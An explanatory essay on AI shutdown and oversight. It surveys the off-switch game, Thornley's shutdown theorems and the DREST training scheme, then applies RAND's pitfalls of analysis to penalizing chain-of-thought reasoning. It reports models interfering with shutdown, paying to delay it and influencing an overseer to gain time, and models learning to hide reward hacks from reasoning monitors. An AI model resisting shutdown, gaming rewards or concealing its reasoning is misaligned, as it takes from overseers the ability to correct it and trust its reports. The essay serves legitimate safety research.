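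This is sensible advice, but it requires the designers to get the robot's uncertainty right, which may be as hard as getting its goals right. Soares and colleagues had already described how designers could get the uncertainty wrong. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it unsure what satisfies them. The agent may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors of this kind to future work.

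Their game also has only one round, and the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how private information changes the incentives. For example, a robot that has read a document the overseer hasn't seen may mistake her reasonable decision for an error.

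### Three theorems and a way out

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to agents with fixed preferences, asked which assumptions cause the trouble, and proved three theorems.

The first shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

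The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent can have a short life or a long one and can discover from zero to five facts in either. When two lives are the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. That gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to that short life. It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

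The third theorem is about patience. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it expects to shut down after today, it will give up today's 50 facts so that it can stay on and find 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up even more, but patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The theorems give designers a list of conditions to examine, because an agent that never interferes with its shutdown button must break at least one of them. The obvious one to break is indifference to interfering, which engineers could try to do by penalizing the agent in training whenever it blocks the button. Thornley objects that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods they penalized, or might learn an aversion too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

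David Thorstad, also a philosopher, is less worried in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that his dog wants to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. He also argues that the theorems can't support predictions of catastrophe without further assumptions about what agents value, since a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. Thornley could accept that obedient agents are possible and still doubt that engineers can tell when they have trained one.

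Thornley chose to break completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally. People break it too. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. You can't represent these preferences by giving each flavor a single number, because pistachio's number would have to equal both mints' numbers, which would make the two mints equal.

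*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Thornley counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent of this kind that wants paperclips would always choose a long life with more paperclips over an equally long one with fewer, but would choose at random between any long life and any short one.

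In practice, most actions leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will then compare actions by adding up the utility each would bring at each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely those times are. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it shuts down early and 50 if it shuts down late, with equal chances. Blocking the shutdown button would reduce those utilities to 9 and 48 but raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90 percent. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer compares 30 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50) with 44.1 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 48) and blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares 60 (10 + 50) with 57 (9 + 48) and doesn't block it.

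This works whether the agent wants paperclips or a larger balance in its user's bank account, so engineers don't have to get its other preferences right. Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defense, for use if training produces neither an agent that does what people want nor one that reliably avoids resisting shutdown. Both of those goals depend on complicated human judgments. For example, delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but delaying it by pleasing the user doesn't. The length of a trajectory is much easier to observe.

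The protection depends on the agent having to give something up to resist shutdown. If it could block the button without giving anything up, the two sums would be equal and it might block it. By the same reasoning, the agent would give up nothing to avoid an accidental shutdown, such as one caused by a flat battery, unless the accident also harmed its work in some other way.

Incomplete preferences have long worried decision theorists because they seem to invite exploitation. Someone with no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its own preferences. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but Thornley only needs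 it to be possible. He is asking which axioms an engineer should want a machine to break, whereas Ellsberg and Raiffa, in their argument about the urn, disagreed about how a reasonable person should choose.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

### Rewarding a coin toss

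Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always takes the option with the highest reward. To make the agent choose randomly between lengths, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DREST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small task many times in a row, and the reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't just alternate between lengths.

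In the version that Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used, the agent collects coins, and the reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *i* is the number of the current attempt, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m*, the most the agent could collect at that length, stops long trajectories from paying more just because they offer more coins.

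With two lengths and λ = 0.9, a perfect first attempt earns 1. A perfect second attempt earns 0.9^½ (about 0.95) if the agent chooses the same length again and 0.9^−½ (about 1.05) if it switches. Over the two attempts, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95, while one that tosses a fair coin earns 2.00 on average. The gap widens with repetition, and on the 32nd attempt an agent that has never switched earns only about a fifth of the undiscounted reward. Thornley and colleagues proved that, over any series of two or more attempts, the best policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

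They measure how "neutral" the agent is by the randomness of its choice of length, using the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.81, and always choosing the same length scores 0. They measure how "useful" the agent is by the share of available coins it collects, given the length it chose.

That definition of usefulness is generous. In one of the grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that always goes for the larger coin collects 4, while one that chooses between the two at random with equal odds collects 3 on average, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad argues that such solutions impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Thornley replies that the random choice is mainly for training.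 In ordinary use, the agent should act like someone who pursues a goal competently but is certain they can't affect when they will die. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether such an agent is useful in the ordinary sense.

### From grids to language models

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first tried the reward on very simple agents, each of which learned to navigate a single grid. The agents became both neutral and useful, but this did not show whether they would behave the same way in situations they had not seen.

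Cullen and colleagues used two standard algorithms to train neural networks on 976 small grids, then tested them on 200 with new layouts. The agents trained with DREST scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DREST agents also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 with both algorithms, against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DREST agents from memorizing those grids.

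They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids, then gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to gain more time. It did so 91 percent of the time when trained with the ordinary reward and 47 percent when trained with DREST. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to choose at random between two options would also do so about 50 percent of the time.

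A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test. The team trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about varied tasks, each offering a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. They tested the models first on similar prompts about new tasks, then on 500 prompts of a different kind, in which a model could choose to make a later shutdown more likely. That choice always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as blocking the button did in the example above.

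| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

Coin tossing can't explain these results, because it would have pulled both models toward 0.5 on the second test. Qwen moved well past 0.5, and Llama started below it and moved further away. This is the most encouraging evidence for the proposal, because the team trained the models only to choose randomly between lengths, and the theory predicted what else would change.

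The remaining probabilities are high for a safety measure. A model that picked its answers at random, with a 30 percent chance of paying each time, would pay at least once in ten opportunities about 97 percent of the time.

The team also checked whether the models had learned the intended rule. When delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, a neutral agent should delay. Qwen favored doing so, but Llama was still reluctant. Llama may have learned something closer to "avoid options that affect shutdown". Thornley distrusted this kind of trained aversion, though it might sound safer, because nobody knows how far it extends.

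### Whether it would hold in a capable agent

All these models chose from short lists of options, and none could really resist shutdown. A capable agent working for days with a web browser and a code editor would have to figure out for itself which actions affected its shutdown and what it would give up by taking them. Cullen and colleagues want to test agents in more realistic computer environments. They have not tested Thornley's central practical claim, that neutrality is easier to train reliably than obedience or good values. If neutrality is just as hard to train reliably, it will probably fail in the same cases as the other two and add little protection.

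A capable agent might also behave neutrally in training because it recognizes that it is being trained, then follow other preferences afterwards. Thornley cites this kind of deception as one reason training for full alignment might fail. Training for a simpler target may give deception less opportunity to develop, but the models in the experiments were too small for the experiments to reveal it.

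The problem of the cranes also remains. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that it guarantees nothing about new agents that a neutral agent might create. The defender argues that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. Both points are plausible, but neither is a theorem, and an agent might build something other than a copy for reasons unrelated to shutdown.

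Experiments show that some current models interfere with shutdown in artificial settings, often to finish a task, and that clearer instructions can greatly reduce or eliminate this. Thorstad takes this as weak evidence about what models would do when a catastrophe was at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes the settings less artificial by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. Researchers could use it to compare a DREST model with an ordinary one halfway through a long job. They would still need to test for covert resistance, because an agent can try to prevent a shutdown request and then comply if it receives one.

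## RAND's rules for analysts, applied to a training decision

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that is going to cheat on a task or get around a shutdown request may write down its plan first, so engineers can sometimes catch it by reading the reasoning. They then have to decide whether training should penalize the model for writing such plans. The penalty would apply to what the model writes, although the engineers' goal is to reduce cheating.

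RAND's analysts had run into this kind of problem in Paxson's bomber study, where choosing by a plausible measure led to the wrong bomber force. Several of them later wrote rules for avoiding such mistakes.

### Rules written after failures

Armen Alchian, who had played the hundred rounds for pennies against Williams, was an early critic of systems analysis. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (1954), he and Kessel warned that systems analyses would do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions in which people used them changed. Kahn and Mann's "Ten Common Pitfalls" began as what they called a "diatribe", but they softened it and removed the classified and personal examples. A colleague, Harvey Lynn, answered with a satire, "Nine Helpful Hints", which they liked enough to include in their planned book.

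One pitfall was caring more about the model than about the question, which Kahn and Mann called "modelism". The abstract of *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959), another RAND paper, also states that the question is important, not the model. In one of Kahn and Mann's examples, two sides divide their military budgets between attack and defense. Even a small set of choices produced 32,400 combinations. Kahn and Mann thought that calculating them all would be "rather useless", because it would do little to help a planner deal with uncertainty or design a better force. They also admitted that they had simply assumed bombs in their model could not be destroyed on the ground. An analyst could run all 32,400 cases without discovering that this assumption mattered.

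### Choosing the wrong criterion

Kahn and Mann compared two nuclear forces to show how much a ranking can depend on the criterion. One can destroy 90 percent of the enemy's targets if it strikes first but only 20 percent if the enemy does. The other can destroy 40 percent either way. The first force looks better to a planner who counts the damage from a first strike. But it gives the enemy a strong reason to attack early, so Kahn and Mann called it an "invitational force". They preferred the second for deterring a surprise attack.

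In 1953, Charles Hitch, later McNamara's comptroller, discussed wartime analysts who had judged convoys by the number of submarines sunk per merchant ship lost. Larger convoys did better on this measure, but they kept ships waiting while they assembled and crowded the ports when they arrived. A navy that looked only at the ratio could therefore lose fewer ships and still deliver less cargo.

Edward Quade, who directed RAND's course on systems analysis for Air Force officers, was still collecting such cases decades later. *Beware the Pitfalls* (Majone and Quade, 1980) describes a study of recreation on the Delaware River. Sanitary engineers used dissolved oxygen as the main sign of water quality, and the economists working with them accepted it without question. The study compared ways of raising oxygen levels in the most polluted stretch, but none of them would have made the river more suitable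 for recreation.

Dissolved oxygen was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. Majone and Quade wanted analysts to know what each proxy leaves out. They did not tell analysts to avoid proxies, since analysts often have nothing else to measure. A death rate, for example, leaves out a great deal about a population's health.

### More than one future

Kahn and Mann distinguished the uncertainty of dice from the uncertainty that arises because people disagree about facts and goals. The first kind only makes the calculation longer. The second is harder to handle because one person can perhaps assign probabilities to everything, as Savage proposed, but a group usually can't agree on them. Kahn and Mann thought a group could at best agree on a range. They therefore wanted a design that would do reasonably well in several possible futures, even if it was not the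 best in the one the planners expected.

They also had to allow for the enemy's response, and they advised preparing for an enemy who is "bright, knowledgeable, and malevolent". Such an enemy uses its resources well, knows any weakness it could have found with reasonable effort, and may do whatever hurts you most, even when that is irrational. A good design should still let you take advantage of an enemy who is none of these things.

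In Kahn and Mann's worked example, planners have $60 million to add to existing defenses. They can buy shelters, local defenses around the target, area defenses that meet bombers further out, or a mixture of local and area defenses. The table gives Kahn and Mann's estimates of the percentage that survives an attack.

| Attack | Shelters | Local defenses | Local and area | Area defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
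| Small | 66 | 58 | 65 | 68 |
| Medium | 38 | 28 | 34 | 32 |
| Large | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A planner who expects a small attack will choose area defenses, for a survival rate two percentage points higher than with shelters. But if the attack is large, only a third as much will survive as with shelters.

### Testing your own proposal

Supporters of area defenses might object that Kahn and Mann had underrated these defenses. Kahn and Mann answered by accepting the supporters' figures and repeating the comparison, which is the *a fortiori* method that Wohlstetter's team had used on air refueling. If area defenses are 10 percent more effective than Kahn and Mann thought, and shelters 10 percent less, area defenses win by 70 to 65 against a small attack and lose by 7 to 21 against a large one. Kahn and Mann then only had to persuade the supporters not to count on a large attack never happening,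 without having to prove that one was likely.

Sometimes an option loses when the analyst accepts everything its opponents believe. The analyst can then do a break-even analysis, which identifies the assumptions that would make two options equally good, and ask whether anyone finds those assumptions believable. Kahn and Mann thought skill in these two techniques separated professionals from amateurs more than anything else.

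They also thought analysts should state what they had left out. The last chapter of their example lists omissions, including mixed forces, unconventional tactics and changes over time. Quade and Boucher (1968) also included a chapter on pitfalls and limitations in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, though they claimed that systems analysis gave better results than any of its alternatives.

### A penalty on written reasoning

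Google has evidence on what happens when training penalizes signs of cheating in a model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

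During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent. An engineer who watched only this figure would conclude that the penalty was working and might apply it to larger models, or even relax other checks because the reasoning looked much cleaner.

However, the 61 percent is a fall in the frequency of certain words, not in cheating. Google also found that features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions themselves. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The last two figures are percentages of the hacks, not of all solutions, so they don't show how often the model cheated.

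As a rough calculation, suppose the model used 100 reward hacks in a batch of problems at the start, and that number rose by the same 26 percent as the features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by about 10 percent, far less than the frequency of the words did. The model may have used fewer words about each hack, or different ones. But someone trying to catch hacks by reading the reasoning would miss about four times as many as before.

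In a similar Google run without the penalty on reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such language. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 26 percent rise, because a model may learn to take more shortcuts during training even without the penalty.

### Which rule would have caught it

The rule about criteria would have caught the mistake most directly. An engineer who asked what the penalty was for would have answered "less cheating" and then needed to count cheating in the solutions as well as words in the reasoning. American officers in Vietnam had the same problem with body counts, which could rise without bringing victory closer. In Google's run, training changed the model to improve the measure, which made the measure less informative as it improved.

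An engineer who planned for a "bright" opponent could have predicted the problem before the run. If training rewards a hack when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it and penalizes the hack when it does, unmentioned hacks will become more common, even if the model isn't plotting anything. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet, so anyone who assumed that models couldn't control their written reasoning would have been relying on an untested assumption.

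The penalty also does badly in a break-even analysis. If engineers fix every hack they can read about, only the silent ones do harm. At the start, 11.2 of every 100 hacks were silent. With 36.4 percent silent, the total would have to fall from 100 to about 31 to keep the number of silent hacks the same, so the penalty would have to cut hacking by 69 percent to break even. If open hacks also do harm, but only a fifth as much as silent ones, the penalty would still have to cut hacking by 41 percent.

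An analyst arguing *a fortiori* would grant the penalty's supporters that a silent hack is no worse than an open one. The penalty would then be worthwhile if it reduced hacking at all. But signs of hacking increased during the run, so even on this assumption, the penalty was worthwhile only if hacking would have increased more without it.

### Evidence from 2025

Google's result had a precedent. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. An engineer deciding in 2026 had good reason to expect something similar.

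The same rules require engineers to test the opposite policy of leaving the reasoning alone. That policy works only if models write down what they are doing. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. If a model already leaves 75 of every 100 hacks out of its reasoning, a penalty can hide at most 25 more. In Google's run, it could have hidden 89. A penalty can therefore hide more when the model's reasoning is a fairly complete record. Such a record is more likely on hard tasks, since the research summary *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25* reports that monitoring stays effective when a task requires reasoning in several steps.

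*Pitfalls of analysis* recommends that analysts create options as well as eliminate them. A third option here is verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to admit reward hacking in their reasoning. According to the July 2025 summary, it reduced undetected exploitation from 88 to 6 percent. An engineer would still have to check whether a model that admits to familiar tricks also admits to new ones.

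The evidence supports a fairly firm recommendation that engineers who rely on a model's written reasoning to catch cheating should not penalize signs of cheating in it. Google now follows this policy. Engineers who do apply such a penalty need a separate way to find cheating in the results. The recommendation doesn't depend on an exact estimate of how harmful silent hacks are, and most of the uncertainty is about how useful the monitoring was to begin with.

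Developers can also apply the penalty by accident, even if they have decided against it. Google applied its penalty accidentally, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a series of similar accidents at Anthropic. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) Redwood Research worries that developers may now miss misconduct in current models or mistake deliberate misconduct for an error. If developers use those models' reasoning to start training new models, the new ones could partly inherit the habit of hiding things. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reading the reasoning, so preventing these accidents had not been a top priority.

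RAND's rules apply when someone is comparing options, but in these cases nobody chose the penalty. The developers needed a routine check of what the training process was rewarding. Better measurements could also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures in reinforcement learning (RL) make a trait more common.

### Perplexity as a limit

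The same rules can test a proxy used in a much larger decision. Suppose AI companies agreed to limit how capable their models may become, and chose perplexity as the measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

The rule about criteria counts against this choice. The aim is to limit what a model can do, and two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

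The rule about opponents also counts against a perplexity limit, because a company that wanted to stay ahead would look for improvements that the limit didn't count. Perplexity could still be useful despite these objections. Companies could combine it with tests of dangerous abilities, or treat a sudden improvement as a reason for closer inspection. In a break-even analysis, analysts would estimate how much more capable a company could make a model while keeping its perplexity fixed. A crude limit might be worth having if the possible gain was slight, but it would give false reassurance if the gain was enormous.

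### What the rules leave open

The rules are better at exposing a bad argument than at choosing between two reasonable ones. Suppose a company shows its model's reasoning to customers, and the reasoning sometimes contains instructions for making a weapon. Penalizing those instructions during training would protect the public but might also teach the model to leave other things out of its reasoning. Under RAND's rules, the company should consider both effects and look for a third option, such as hiding the reasoning from customers. The rules don't determine how much loss of monitoring is acceptable if no such option exists.

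Some of the advice also conflicts. Kahn and Wiener's later list of ten pitfalls, in *Ways To Go Wrong*, begins with criteria that are too narrow. But a broad criterion forces analysts to compare more things they can't measure, as Paxson's successors found when they tried to analyze air warfare as a whole. Majone and Quade warn analysts against ignoring important consequences and also against attempting more than time allows. Both warnings are sound, but they don't help an engineer with a week before a training run decide which consequences to leave out.

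The advice to plan for a malevolent opponent has no natural stopping point either. An engineer can always imagine a model that hides its cheating from one more test. Kahn and Mann recommended "some insurance" against the worst case but left the amount to judgment.
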